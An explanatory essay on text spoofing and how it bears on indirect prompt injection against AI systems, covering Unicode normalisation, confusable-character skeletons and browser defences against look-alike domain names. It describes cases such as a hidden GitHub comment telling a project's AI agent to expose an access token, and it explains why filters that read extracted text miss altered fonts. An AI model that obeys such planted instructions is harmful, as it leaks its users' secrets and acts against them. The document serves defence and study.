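# Look-alike characters, altered fonts and prompt injection: what the history of text spoofing predicts

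## How stored text and visible text come apart

Text spoofing makes the text a person sees on a screen differ from the text a computer stores and processes. It works because computers store text as numbers and turn them into shapes only for display, and because the link between number and shape is less fixed than most readers suppose. Since the early 2000s, people have used it to imitate web addresses, disguise source code and get email past filters. More recently, researchers have tried it on AI systems that read web pages and documents for their users.

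Defenders have three old remedies. Normalisation converts variants that Unicode, the standard catalogue of the world's characters, defines as equivalent into the same numbers. Rendering checks draw the page, read the image with optical character recognition (OCR) and compare the result with the stored text. An allow-list admits only approved items. How well each remedy works when an attacker alters the font but not the characters depends on where the deception happens between the stored number and the displayed shape.

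### From a number to a shape

When someone types the small letter a, the computer stores the number 97, which Unicode writes in hexadecimal as U+0061. That number is the letter's code point. Programs search, compare and copy text by its code points, without using the characters' shapes.

A font supplies the shape, called a glyph, for each code point it covers, and numbers its glyphs in its own order. According to Microsoft's font specification, a character table in the font file maps character codes to glyph numbers. To display the letter a, software looks up its code, 97, in the table, finds a glyph number (68, for example), and draws the outline stored under that number. If the font doesn't cover a code, the table should point to glyph 0, a special shape that represents a missing character.

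Nothing in this chain checks that outline 68 looks like an a. *General Structure*, the design chapter of the Unicode Consortium's standard, states that a font and its rendering process define "an arbitrary mapping from Unicode characters to glyphs", and it leaves the shapes to font makers. This freedom is useful because an Arabic letter changes form with its place in the word, and many fonts draw f and i together as one joined glyph. Microsoft also describes "last-resort" fonts, which deliberately give a whole range of characters the same placeholder, so an odd-looking character table doesn't prove an attack.

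The Consortium also distinguishes plain text, which is a bare sequence of character codes, from rich text, which adds fonts, sizes, colours and links. Anyone can recover the plain text by stripping out these additions, which is usually convenient. But a program that does this also discards the font, and without the font it can't work out what a reader saw.

### From a web page to an AI system's answer

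An AI assistant that looks something up depends on external resources, meaning web pages, files or messages from outside that it reads while doing a task. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's 2026 documentation for a service that lets its Claude models read the web, describes a typical sequence. The model decides to fetch an address, and the service retrieves the full text of the page or, if the address leads to a PDF, extracts its text. The model then analyses the text and answers. In the newer version of the tool, the model can write code to cut the text down to the relevant parts before analysing it.

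The middle step is text extraction, which means reading the stored code points out of a page or document without rendering it. Rendering means drawing the text with its fonts and styles, as a person sees it. None of the steps that Anthropic describes requires rendering, and the tool does not support pages that a browser has to assemble with JavaScript. A developer can add an input filter, a program that checks text for harmful content before the model acts on it, between extraction and the model, but the filter receives the same extracted text. The model can therefore use a page to answer a question, or to take an action such as sending an email, without any software having rendered the page. The page is then rendered only if the user opens it in a browser. Anthropic warns developers that using the tool on untrusted input alongside sensitive data risks leaking that data.

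Other systems work from the drawn page. *LoginTrap* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents (AI programs that operate websites for a user), lists rendered visual elements among the channels through which hostile content can enter, along with page text, HTML markup and the descriptions that browsers prepare for screen readers. An agent that works from screenshots receives glyphs, so a font that fools a person may well fool the agent too. By contrast, *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) reports that most coding agents on GitHub, the site where programmers keep and discuss their code, receive the raw text of a discussion.

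The format of a model's input affects how often it follows planted instructions, even when no fonts have been altered. Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed web pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed them in up to 8% of cases when given plain text, but the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure. Extracting plain text removes any indication that a sentence came from a comment or a metadata field, and the models apparently made some use of that information.

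### Three mismatches

Stored and visible text can disagree at three points along the way.

Confusables, which many writers call homoglyphs, are characters or strings that look identical or very similar to others with different code points. For example, most fonts draw the Cyrillic small a (code point 1072) exactly like the Latin a (code point 97). The fonts are correct, and Unicode deliberately keeps letters of different scripts distinct even when they look identical. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capitals shaped like B have different small forms (b, β and в), so a computer could not convert them to lowercase correctly if they shared one code point. Software can compare look-alike strings by converting each to a skeleton, a form in which one representative replaces all the confusables of a group.

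An invisible character is a code point that a font draws as nothing. If one is added to "ab", the computer stores three characters but the reader still sees "ab". A reordering character changes the order in which display software arranges the characters around it. Reordering is possible because Unicode stores text in logical order, roughly the order in which people read and type it, and the display software then lays out Hebrew or Arabic from right to left. Reordering characters control that layout, and they can make a stored "abc" appear as "cba". Both kinds of character have legitimate uses in multilingual text. Nakibly and Babo point out that invisible characters can also carry an entire message that no reader sees.

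Font remapping uses ordinary characters with an altered font. The font displays a code point with another character's glyph, or assigns a misleading code point to a glyph. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of code 97, which a normal font displays as "a" and an altered one displays as "b", or as whatever the attacker chooses. Because web pages and PDF files can include their own fonts, the altered font can travel with the document, and the attacker doesn't need to change anything on the reader's computer.

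Defences will depend largely on where the evidence of spoofing lies. A program can detect confusable or invisible characters in the stored text by looking for a Cyrillic code point in an English word or a code point that has no shape. A remapped font may leave no such trace, because every stored character can be an ordinary letter, although the letters may spell nonsense. The evidence of tampering is then in the font file and on the rendered page.

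Stored and visible text can also differ without any odd characters or fonts. A page can contain normal text in a part that browsers never display, or in a style that makes it impossible to see. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions in PDF files, groups altered fonts, hidden comments and invisible PDF text together as cases where a program extracts something different from what the document shows. This grouping is sensible for studying the effect on a model but a little too broad for defence, because looking for undisplayed text will not catch a font that displays every stored character with a false shape.

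### Harm in the visible text, harm in the stored text

The gap can work in two directions, and the same technique can serve both.

Sometimes the visible text is harmful and the stored text is harmless or meaningless. With a look-alike web address, the customer sees the name of a bank while the software reads an unrelated string. In December 2025, the security company LayerX applied the idea to AI assistants. It made a page whose stored text was mostly fan fiction about a video game, and used a custom font to make the browser show directions that would lead a user to hand over control of the computer. The company reports that all eleven assistants it asked, none of which rendered the page, found no security concern. LayerX describes fonts as a means of prompt injection, but in this test no instruction reached the model. The directions were for the user, and the assistants gave false reassurance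 about the page.

In the other direction, the harm is in the stored text, so a person sees a harmless document while the machine reads an instruction. Xiong and colleagues did this with altered fonts. Cruder methods also work, as a case from July 2026 shows. Nakibly and Babo found a report on the page of Google's Gemini CLI project that looked to the maintainers like a routine complaint about a crash. Its raw text also contained a comment, which GitHub never displays, with an instruction for the project's own AI agent to expose an access token.

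When harmful wording appears only in the visible text, an input filter that reads extracted text cannot find it. When the wording is in the stored text, the filter receives the whole instruction but no information about whether a reader can see it. Murray (2025) argues in *PhantomLint* that methods which analyse text alone cannot, by definition, distinguish a document with visible instructions from one with hidden instructions. Murray's own paper is an example, since it visibly quotes many such instructions and hides none. This limitation leads to false alarms. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub discussions for typical phrases, 123 candidates remained after a first clean-up, but 116 of these turned out, when read, to be coincidental English, security reports quoting an attack, or tests of detection software.

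### Indirect prompt injection

A large language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved material in one stream of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this by adding text that overrides the original instructions. Early work assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for instructions placed in an external resource so that an AI system reading it will follow them. The attacker needs no access to the system, only a page, email or file that the system is likely to read. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger, and they demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. The Bing Chat sidebar in the Edge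 browser could read whatever page the user had open, and they observed that text on the page affected the model even when the user could not see it.

Under this definition, an instruction need not be hidden, and one in large type would work as well. Hiding it helps an attacker mainly when a person might look at the source, such as a user with the page open, a recruiter reading a CV, or a maintainer who would delete a suspicious comment. If nobody looks at the source, as when a program collects pages overnight, hiding the instruction gains an attacker little. People who do look are often a safeguard that nobody designed into the system. If the system has no effective input filter and acts without asking for confirmation, a person looking at the page may be the only check, and hiding the instruction removes it. Greshake and colleagues noted in 2023 that some systems did not apply their input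 filtering to retrieved material, and warned that the danger would grow as systems ran with less oversight.

Khodayari and colleagues found that about 70% of the instructions in their web sample were in parts of a page that browsers never render. Many of these were notices asking automated visitors to leave personal data or copyrighted text alone, so we can't assume that hidden text is usually hostile. Site owners have an obvious reason to put such notices there, since automated visitors can read the parts of a page that browsers don't display.

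### What each kind of evidence can settle

Some firm limits on defences follow from reasoning alone, without experiment. If the standard leaves glyph shapes to fonts, no software can determine what a reader saw by inspecting only the code points. This reasoning does not show how often anyone exploits such limits, or whether real programs conform to the standard.

Two studies measured how often prompt injection occurs, but neither included a check for remapped fonts, so a low count in either is weak evidence about altered fonts. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 known phrases, so they would have missed an instruction in unusual words. They also tested whether each instruction was visible, using conditions such as size, colour contrast and position, but they did not check which glyph the font displayed for each code point. Text in a remapped font could therefore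 have passed as visible. Nakibly and Babo searched for concealment instead of wording and found attacks in only about one of every 3.3 million GitHub items, but they did not search for font remapping.

An audit checks whether each product on a list has a given weakness and whether the maker has fixed it. The findings can be definite, but only for the products and versions tested. A case report, like the one about the Gemini CLI project, proves that somebody tried an attack outside the laboratory and may show whom it was meant for. Case reports don't show how often such attacks happen, and they leave out attacks that stayed hidden, because only those that someone noticed become public.

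Controlled tests give the best evidence of cause, because the experimenter can change only the font, the file format or the model. Nakibly and Babo tested five models on the 43 attacks they had found in GitHub discussions. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the researchers removed the hidden comments from the text. The 19% figure applies only to that model and will become outdated as companies replace it. The result for removing the comments should hold for longer, because an instruction that never reaches a model cannot influence it.

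## What can be decided from the characters alone

The Unicode Consortium publishes several procedures that compare or check text by its code points alone. Because they need neither a font nor a picture of the page, almost any program can run them with little computation. Their rules are exact enough that anyone can work out on paper which disguises a conforming program will catch, but only testing can show whether a particular browser or filter conforms.

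### What normalisation merges

Unicode often allows more than one way to store a character. A computer can store Ç as a single code point, or as a plain C followed by a combining cedilla, and a program that only compares code points will treat the two as different. Normalisation removes such differences. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines two kinds of equivalence. Canonical equivalence covers strings that represent the same character and should always look the same, such as the two versions of Ç. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers variants that may look different, such as a superscript 9 and an ordinary 9.

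Unicode has four normalisation forms because software must choose which of two kinds of equivalence to apply and whether to leave accented letters in parts or join them up again.

| Equivalence applied | Accented letters left in parts | Accented letters joined up |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | NFD | NFC |
| Canonical and compatibility | NFKD | NFKC |

In every case the software first splits composite characters into their parts and sorts the accents and other marks into a fixed order. For NFC and NFKC it then recombines the parts wherever Unicode has a suitable single character.

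NFKC merges far more characters than NFC does. It turns full-width letters, the wide Latin letters used in East Asian typesetting, into ordinary ones. It also removes the circles from circled letters, turns the single character for the Roman numeral IV into the letters I and V, and splits a joined "ffi" into three letters. This helps with matching but destroys information. An i with a superscript 9, for example, becomes "i9", which reads as a label rather than a power. The Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". A filter can search an NFKC copy, but replacing the original with that copy will damage some documents.

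Even NFKC does not convert the Cyrillic a to the Latin a, because Unicode's equivalences link versions of the same character and these are different characters. It does convert a full-width a, which is a version of the Latin a. NFKC also leaves most invisible characters in place. None of the four normalization forms changes text made up entirely of ASCII characters (the 128 basic codes, which include the unaccented English letters, the digits and common punctuation).

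### How a skeleton works

To match strings that look alike but are not equivalent, the Consortium has a separate procedure in Unicode Technical Standard 39 (UTS #39). The current version, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), computes a skeleton in four steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Remove the characters that Unicode classes as ignorable by default, most of which are invisible.
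3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype, the representative of its look-alike group in the Consortium's confusables data. A character with no entry in the data stays as it is.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. The Consortium's example is "paypal" in Latin letters and an imitation with a Cyrillic a in both places. The Latin string stays the same. In the imitation, step 3 replaces each Cyrillic a with a Latin one, so both skeletons are "paypal" and the program reports a match. The stored strings still differ, so the program can also report that they aren't the same name.

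The result can only be as good as the confusables data. The file has entries for 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. Contributors used programs to search large numbers of fonts for characters with identical glyphs, and volunteers, including native speakers of languages with different writing systems, supplied more lists. The Consortium then examined the candidates in common fonts, including those that the major operating systems use for menus and address bars, and dropped any pair that always looked distinct at normal sizes, so the table reflects how ordinary fonts draw characters.

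The Unicode Consortium's test for confusable characters produces some false matches and misses some real ones. To keep the procedure fast, the Consortium makes the relation transitive, so if X matches Y and Y matches Z, X must match Z. For instance, the dotless ı and the ordinary i count as confusable because they look the same under an accent, so they match even where the dot is plainly visible. The data also covers only single characters that resemble another character or sequence, so it misses two different sequences for the Tamil word *shri* that look exactly the same on some very common platforms.

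A skeleton is no use as text. It replaces the digit 1 with the small letter l, so the number 11 becomes "ll", and it replaces œ with "oe". The Consortium describes the output as a hodgepodge of scripts and says that nobody should use it to normalise identifiers. A developer could not clean a web page for an AI model by replacing the page's text with its skeleton.

Skeletons are also unsuitable for long-term storage. The Consortium guarantees that text normalised under one version of Unicode stays normalised in later versions, provided that all the text's characters were already assigned in the earlier version. It gives no such guarantee for skeletons, because it revises the confusables data as it learns more. Anyone who stores skeletons has to recompute them at each update, and two systems can exchange them only if both use the same version. Updates don't reach all software at once. Unicode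 18.0 came out in September 2026, and ICU, a widely used software library that implements the standard, adopted it in October, according to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026).

### Right-to-left text

Before 2023 the procedure compared characters in their stored order, which can differ from the order on the screen. *Source Code Handling* (Davis, 2023) gives the example of two variable names in a computer program. One is stored as a Latin A, the Hebrew letter alef and the digit 1, and the other as A, 1, alef. On a left-to-right line both appear as A, 1, alef, because the display rules place an alef and a digit that follows it from right to left.

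The Consortium responded with an extended procedure called bidiSkeleton ("bidi" is short for bidirectional). It first puts the characters into display order, moves combining marks back behind their letters, and replaces characters that the display would mirror, such as < and >. Then it runs the four steps above. The two variable names now produce the same skeleton. Software can skip the extra steps for text without right-to-left letters, because they make no difference there.

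Whether two strings look alike depends on the direction of the surrounding line as well as on their characters. UTS #39 gives an example of two strings that look the same on a left-to-right line and clearly different on a right-to-left one. A program that compares strings therefore needs the direction as an input or has to assume one, and the standard's default is left to right. The Unicode Consortium developed this direction-aware comparison for source code, for which it also issued a separate standard, UTS #55.

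### Mixed scripts and restriction levels

Mixed-script detection works on a single string, whereas a skeleton comparison needs two. Unicode lists the scripts that use each character, and a string is mixed if no script appears in the lists for all its characters. Digits and most punctuation count as belonging to every script, and the rules allow for writing systems that normally combine several scripts, such as Japanese.

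UTS #39 uses this test to sort identifiers into six restriction levels:

1. ASCII-Only admits the 128 basic characters.
2. Single Script adds strings in any one script.
3. Highly Restrictive adds Latin letters combined with the normal Chinese, Japanese or Korean mixtures.
4. Moderately Restrictive adds Latin combined with one other widely used script, but not with Cyrillic or Greek.
5. Minimally Restrictive adds any other mixture, such as "Toys-Я-Us".
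6. Unrestricted covers everything else.

An application can also require that strings at levels 1 to 5 use only characters from an approved set, such as the Consortium's General Security Profile. Any character missing from the profile's file counts as restricted.

The tests detect different things. The table applies the rules to four of the Consortium's examples under the General Security Profile.

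| Genuine string | Look-alike | Same after NFKC? | Same skeleton? | Look-alike is mixed-script? | Strictest level that admits the look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paypal | Cyrillic a in both places | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| scope | All letters Cyrillic | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Circle | Digit 1 for the letter l | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| ljeto (Croatian for "summer") | l and j stored as one character | Yes | Yes | No | 6 |

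Only the skeleton comparison matches all four pairs. Even the strictest level accepts some look-alikes, such as "Circ1e". Mixed-script detection is best treated as an easy way to catch one common kind of imitation when there is no other string to compare against.

### The conditions for using them

The Consortium designed all of this for identifiers, which are short strings, such as domain names and usernames, that each refer to one thing. Restricting the characters in an identifier is reasonable because its owner can choose another name. The Consortium states that these exclusions do not affect the use of the same characters in general text. An English article about Greek mathematics or Russian poetry will often mix scripts, and a rule against mixing would wrongly reject it.

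The tests that compare skeletons also need a reference string, because they check whether one string looks like another. A domain name registry can compare each new application with the names it has already registered. A browser can compare an address with a list of sites the user trusts, and some browser rules do use skeletons. Leroy (2022), in *Mixed-script detection in identifier chunks*, judges that comparing the identifiers in use with one another handles spoofing more comprehensively than looking for mixed scripts.

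Without a reference string to compare against, software can only check whether a string has a look-alike in another script. The Latin word "circle" can be imitated entirely in Cyrillic, but that doesn't make circle.com suspicious. The Unicode Consortium warns that such a test is likely to flag a large number of legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. It suggests using context instead, for example by warning the user when the Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" appears before .com.

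Running text seldom comes with a reference. When an AI system fetches an unfamiliar page, nobody has a genuine copy to compare it with. However, a filter that searches for known phrases, as Khodayari and colleagues did, can treat each phrase as a reference and look for its skeleton in the skeleton of the page. This should find a listed phrase even if someone has replaced its letters with look-alikes, but it will miss an instruction that uses other wording.

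The third condition is that writers of other scripts can tolerate the side effects. In Persian, an invisible character called a non-joiner visibly distinguishes the word for "names of" from the word for "a letter". Malayalam needs the same character to write "eyewitness" correctly, and Sinhala needs a related one for "Sri Lanka". A filter that deletes every invisible character misspells these words. Step 2 of the skeleton procedure also deletes these characters, which is acceptable in a value used for comparison but would not be in the text itself.

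The General Security Profile has excluded joiners and non-joiners by default since Unicode 15.0. The Consortium admits that a blanket exclusion makes it impossible to write some common words properly as identifiers. It offers detailed rules for allowing these characters only where they normally change a word's appearance, but the rules are imperfect. Tamil needs a joiner in just one case, and most of the Tamil sequences the rules allow look the same with or without it.

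The restriction levels also affect some users more than others. ASCII-Only barely affects English speakers but excludes every name in Arabic or Hindi script. Moderately Restrictive allows Latin letters beside Arabic ones but not beside Greek or Cyrillic ones, because those two alphabets share so many shapes with Latin. Greek and Russian users therefore can't use mixed names that are ordinary to them.

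### Checking the text that the program will use

A filter's result applies only to the text it checked. *Unicode Security Considerations*, a 2010 report from the Unicode Consortium, illustrates the danger with a "gatekeeper", a program that inspects incoming text and passes on what it classifies as safe. Suppose the gatekeeper blocks the word "delete". If the word arrives in circled letters, the gatekeeper finds no match and lets it in. When a later component applies NFKC, the circled letters become a plain "delete" that no check has examined. Changing capitals to small letters or silently removing a character from the middle of a word can cause the same failure if it happens after the check.

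The Unicode Consortium no longer maintains that report, and its notice *Stabilized Technical Report* warns that some of the recommendations may conflict with newer standards. The point about gatekeepers doesn't depend on the version of Unicode, though, and it was already old in 2010. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode as bytes, at first let software accept several byte sequences for the same character. A gatekeeper could block the backslash, which can give access to other directories on a server, and still miss a longer encoding of it. A 2004 draft by the Consortium cites a Microsoft security bulletin and a white paper on an exploit of this kind. By then the Consortium had changed the definition of UTF-8 to forbid programs from interpreting the longer forms.

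Similarly, if a user registry treats two spellings of a name as different but the access control system treats them as the same, a newcomer can register a variant of someone else's name and receive that person's access rights.

MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, has listed the mistake since 2006 as "Validate Before Canonicalize". It recommends converting input once to the application's own internal form, then checking it. The right form is the one the application uses, even if another is more heavily normalised. If a filter checks an NFKC copy of a page while the model receives the original, the two are still processing different text. A conventional program's code determines whether circled letters will count as "delete", but developers have to test a language model to find out.

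### Same characters, different fonts

Correct ordering ensures that the filter and the model process the same characters, but not that a person looking at the page would read those characters. When a font has been altered, no check on the characters can ensure that they match what a person reads.

Two documents can contain the same code points in the same order and still display different text. An ordinary font displays the stored string "abc" as abc, while an altered font can display it as xyz. A test that examines only the characters receives "abc" from both documents, so it must give the same answer for both. It therefore either passes the altered document or wrongly flags the ordinary one.

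A document can be represented as a pair (s, f), where s is its sequence of code points and f is its font. A character-only test is a function T of s alone, so it returns the same result, T(s), for (s, f) and (s, g), whatever the fonts f and g.

Some detectors, including language models, may give different answers each time they check the same text, but this randomness doesn't help them tell the two documents apart, because the chance of an alarm is still the same for both. A detector that flagged 90% of altered copies of a text would also flag 90% of the honest copies.

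The argument has two premises. First, the test receives only code points, which is true of any filter placed after text extraction. Second, the same code points can look different in different fonts. The Unicode Consortium's core standard allows this, and the altered fonts of LayerX and of Xiong and colleagues demonstrate it.

None of the procedures in this section can detect an altered font, because they examine only the stored characters. If the stored text consists of ASCII letters, all four normalisation forms leave it unchanged, it uses a single script, and it meets the strictest restriction level. Its skeleton is the same whichever font the document uses. Better confusables data would not help, because the data records how characters look in ordinary fonts, and the attacker has supplied a different one. A more capable language model reading the same extracted text could judge whether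 it is harmful, but not whether it matches what the page displays.

However, the argument compares an honest and a deceptive document with the same stored text, without establishing how often the honest one would occur. If almost nobody would write a given text honestly, a test can treat that text as suspicious.

Private-use characters are the clearest case. Unicode assigns these code points no meaning, so that people can agree privately to use them for things such as logos or characters missing from the standard. A program can easily detect a whole paragraph of them, which means nothing without its font. The General Security Profile already restricts them in identifiers. In a document, their presence is a reason to look more closely, because the meaning depends on the font, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

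Meaningless text is another clue. If a font consistently swaps one letter for another, a sentence that is readable on the screen will usually be stored as gibberish, which a language model or even a spelling checker can detect. Product codes, encrypted messages and unfamiliar languages will cause false alarms. The clue is also weaker when most of a page is ordinary prose, as on LayerX's page of fan fiction, because one strange passage may barely change the whole page's score.

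Invisible characters are also detectable, since they are present in the stored text. The conformance rules in Unicode 18.0 are now clearer about which uses are legitimate for variation selectors, the invisible characters that determine which form of the preceding character is displayed. The Unicode Consortium also recommends that software make non-conformant variation selectors visible, because research has shown that sequences of them can be used against AI applications.

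## Measurements of look-alike domain names and browser defences

Look-alike domain names, which security researchers call homographs, are one of the oldest forms of text spoofing on the web and the one researchers have counted for the longest time. An attacker registers a name that looks like a bank's, puts a copy of the bank's site there and sends people a link.

Domain names originally allowed only English letters, digits and hyphens. Internationalised domain names (IDNs) allow other scripts, but software uses an encoding called Punycode to convert each one to the original character set before looking it up. Chromium's documentation page *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome* gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes xn--bb-eka.at. The conversion keeps the ordinary letters, encodes the others with their positions, and puts the marker xn-- in front. It is reversible, so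 a browser can display either form, and most browser defences are rules for choosing which one to show.

### Three demonstrations

In 2002 Evgeniy Gabrilovich and Alex Gontmakher described the attack using look-alike domain names and showed that it was possible by registering a look-alike of microsoft.com that contained two Russian letters. No rule stopped them at the registry, the organisation that runs a top-level domain (the last part of a name, such as .com or .jp). The next year ICANN, which coordinates the world's domain names, and several registries published a guideline under which each registry accepts only the characters on its own list. *ShamFinder* (Suzuki, Chiba and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the danger was still mostly theoretical because few browsers could handle internationalised domain names (IDNs).

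By 2005 several browsers could display internationalized domain names (IDNs). That January, Eric Johanson reported to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that a "paypal" address with one Cyrillic a looked like the real one in its browser. In the public record of the report, Mozilla's *Protect against homograph attacks (spoofing using punycode IDNs)*, a developer at Opera, another browser maker, replied that a warning on every IDN would be maddening for Chinese and Japanese users, and that the people who register names should limit the combinations they accept. In February Mozilla (2005) announced that its browsers would temporarily display all IDNs as Punycode. It later restored the normal display for top-level domains whose registries published a list of permitted characters and prevented different owners from holding look-alike names. CircleID's *Mozilla Implements TLD Whitelist for Firefox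 in Response to IDN Homographs* reports that 21 top-level domains were on the whitelist.

Browsers also came to check domain names for mixed scripts, but a look-alike written entirely in one script could pass that check. *Phishing with Unicode Domains* (Zheng, 2017) describes buying a name that Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed as apple.com although every letter before the dot was Cyrillic. Google fixed the problem in Chrome 58. Mozilla declined to change Firefox. It replied that a program can't detect single-script look-alikes and that, where a registry doesn't protect against them, domain owners would have to register the look-alikes themselves.

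### What registries can refuse

A registry can refuse to register a look-alike domain name, which protects every browser and email program at once. Its simplest tool is a list of permitted characters. Japan's .jp accepts English letters, digits, hyphens, the two Japanese syllabaries and a set of Chinese characters. As Suzuki and colleagues note, nobody can register an accented imitation of an English name there, because the list has no accented letters. The .com registry serves the whole world, and in May 2019 its lists drew on 97 Unicode blocks, which are ranges of related characters.

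Some registries also treat look-alikes as variants of one name, and reserve them for the same owner or block them. Mozilla cited this practice when it refused to change Firefox after Zheng's report. If one company owns both the Latin and the Cyrillic version of a name, hiding the Cyrillic one would punish an honest customer for the failings of other registries. Donuts, which has more than 200 top-level domains, went further. Murphy (2021), in *Donuts offers name spinner to show potential attacks*, reported that once a customer registers a name, Donuts blocks its look-alikes across all those domains. The block does not cover .com or any other company's domains.

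The rules leave gaps even where registries apply them. A ban on mixing scripts does not block a name written entirely in Cyrillic, or an English name with an accent added. After Zheng's demonstration, UASG (2017), an industry group that promotes IDNs, responded that registries had adopted policies against mixing scripts within a name. Those policies would not have blocked Zheng's domain name, which used only one script. Later in 2017 or soon after, Liu, Lu and colleagues applied to register ten look-alikes of well-known names through GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names, and GoDaddy approved all ten (*A Reexamination of Internationalized Domain Names*, 2018).

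Trusting registries also weakened Firefox's own checks. A tester found that Firefox displayed a mixed Latin and Cyrillic imitation of Mozilla's add-ons site in Unicode when the name ended in .org, but in Punycode when it ended in .ru. A Mozilla developer explained that this was intentional, because the .org registry was on the trusted list and Firefox therefore relied on that registry's rules. Another problem, raised in a review at Mozilla, was that no registry controls the names that a service such as Blogspot gives to its users' sites, because those names sit one level below the name that the registry sold.

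ICANN has since revised its guideline, which ICANN (2024) describes as a way to reduce confusion among users. According to Punycoder's *IDN homograph attack*, a reference page updated in September 2026, version 4.1 has applied since April 2025 to the generic registries under contract with ICANN, such as .com. Under this version, registries should publish character lists, limit the mixing of scripts and manage variants. Look-alikes written in a single script can still be registered.

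### Punycode as a safe display

If a registry accepts a doubtful name, the browser can still avoid showing it in its deceptive form. Zheng's address then appears as xn--80ak6aa92e.com, which doesn't look like Apple's. The browser can do this without establishing that the name is fraudulent, because a legitimate address shown this way still works, although it is harder to read.

Chromium lists the conditions under which Chrome falls back to Punycode. Chrome checks each part of an address separately for characters outside the set that the Unicode Consortium recommends for identifiers, mixtures of Latin with Cyrillic or Greek, digits from two numeral systems, and invisible characters, among other things. Another rule covers names like Zheng's, in which every letter has a Latin look-alike. Chrome shows these in Punycode unless the top-level domain belongs to the same script as the name or, like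 .ru, hosts many names in that script. A program can therefore detect such names if it uses the top-level domain as context, contrary to Mozilla's reply in 2017.

Mozilla refused such a rule because it wanted every supported script to have equal standing and a name that worked in one copy of Firefox to work in all of them. Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm* lists single-script look-alikes as a drawback of its system. These aims are reasonable for a browser with users all over the world, but the resulting system leaves people who trust the address bar at risk of being deceived.

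Suzuki and colleagues object that users who see an address in Punycode can't tell why it looks strange or which name someone was imitating. They propose showing the readable name with the substituted letter marked, but they did not test whether this helps. Punycode also doesn't help someone choose between two Chinese names, since both would be unreadable.

The fallback protects people only in programs that use it. *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) notes that many email programs display the decoded form of a sender's domain. Liu and colleagues found eight mobile browsers that showed the page's title in the address bar when opening an IDN. A site's owner can choose any title, so a fraudster could use a brand's real address, written in ordinary letters.

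### Comparison with names people know

Chrome also removes accents from the address, computes its skeleton (the comparison form that replaces look-alikes with one representative) and checks it against the skeletons of popular domains. If the skeleton matches one of them, as googlé.com matches google.com, Chrome shows the address in Punycode.

In a separate check, Chrome blocks a page with a full-page warning if its address has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains or a site the user has recently visited and used. Chrome exempts sites the user uses regularly, sites on a built-in list and sites whose warnings the user has dismissed. A company that owns a look-alike of its own name can avoid the warning by redirecting visitors to its main address.

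The comparison can protect only the names on the list. Suzuki and colleagues found more look-alikes for myetherwallet.com, a cryptocurrency site ranked about 7,400th among .com names, than for any other domain, including google.com. They also traced look-alikes on lists of malicious sites back to the names being imitated. For 91 of these look-alikes, the original was not among the 1,000 most popular domains. Chrome partly fills this gap by also comparing names with the visitor's own recent sites, because a small bank's customers probably visit that bank's site.

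Password managers don't rely on appearance because they already store the correct address. They fill in a password only if the site's address matches it exactly, so replacing a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one prevents the match. Opera's developer made the same point about its password tool in 2005, and both Zheng and Chromium recommend or rely on this method.

### How many look-alikes people have registered

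Holgers, Watson and Gribble published an early measurement, *Cutting through the Confusion*, in 2006. They recorded nine days of web traffic from a computer science department at the University of Washington, then searched for registered look-alikes of every site the department had visited and of the 500 most popular sites in the Alexa ranking. Two later teams started from lists of registered IDNs instead.

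| Study | Names examined | Test for a look-alike | Look-alikes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holgers and colleagues | Possible imitations of visited sites and of the Alexa 500 | Up to three substitutions from a Unicode Consortium list | 237 and 162 |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.47 million IDNs in 56 top-level domains | Similarity of the drawn name to one of 1,000 popular names | 1,516 |
| Suzuki and colleagues | 955,512 IDNs in .com | Letter-by-letter comparison with 10,000 popular .com names | 3,280 |

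The figures do not form a trend. Most of the look-alikes that Holgers and colleagues found used only Latin letters and similar ASCII characters, such as a capital I in place of a small l, and only 24 of the 162 and 29 of the 237 contained other Unicode characters. The two later teams counted only IDNs, but they used different lists of popular names and different tests.

The number of look-alikes a study finds depends heavily on its test. When Suzuki and colleagues used only the Unicode Consortium's confusables data, they found 436. They then drew 52,457 characters in one font and treated two characters as confusable if their images differed by at most four pixels, which raised the total to 3,280. Paid volunteers gave pairs that differed by four pixels an average score of 3.57, where 5 meant "very confusing", and pairs that differed by five pixels an average of 2.57. The four-pixel limit is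 therefore sensible for single letters in that font, but the team did not test whole names, which are what people read.

Many of the additional look-alikes have accents, and some are ordinary words. The most frequently looked-up names in the sample included perú.com and döviz.com, a working portal whose name is Turkish for foreign currency. A count of look-alikes inevitably includes names whose owners meant no harm.

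### What the owners did with them

Holgers and colleagues visited every look-alike they found. About 45% showed advertisements, and only 1.3% copied the real site. Those copies were parodies or warnings about look-alikes, and none asked for sensitive information.

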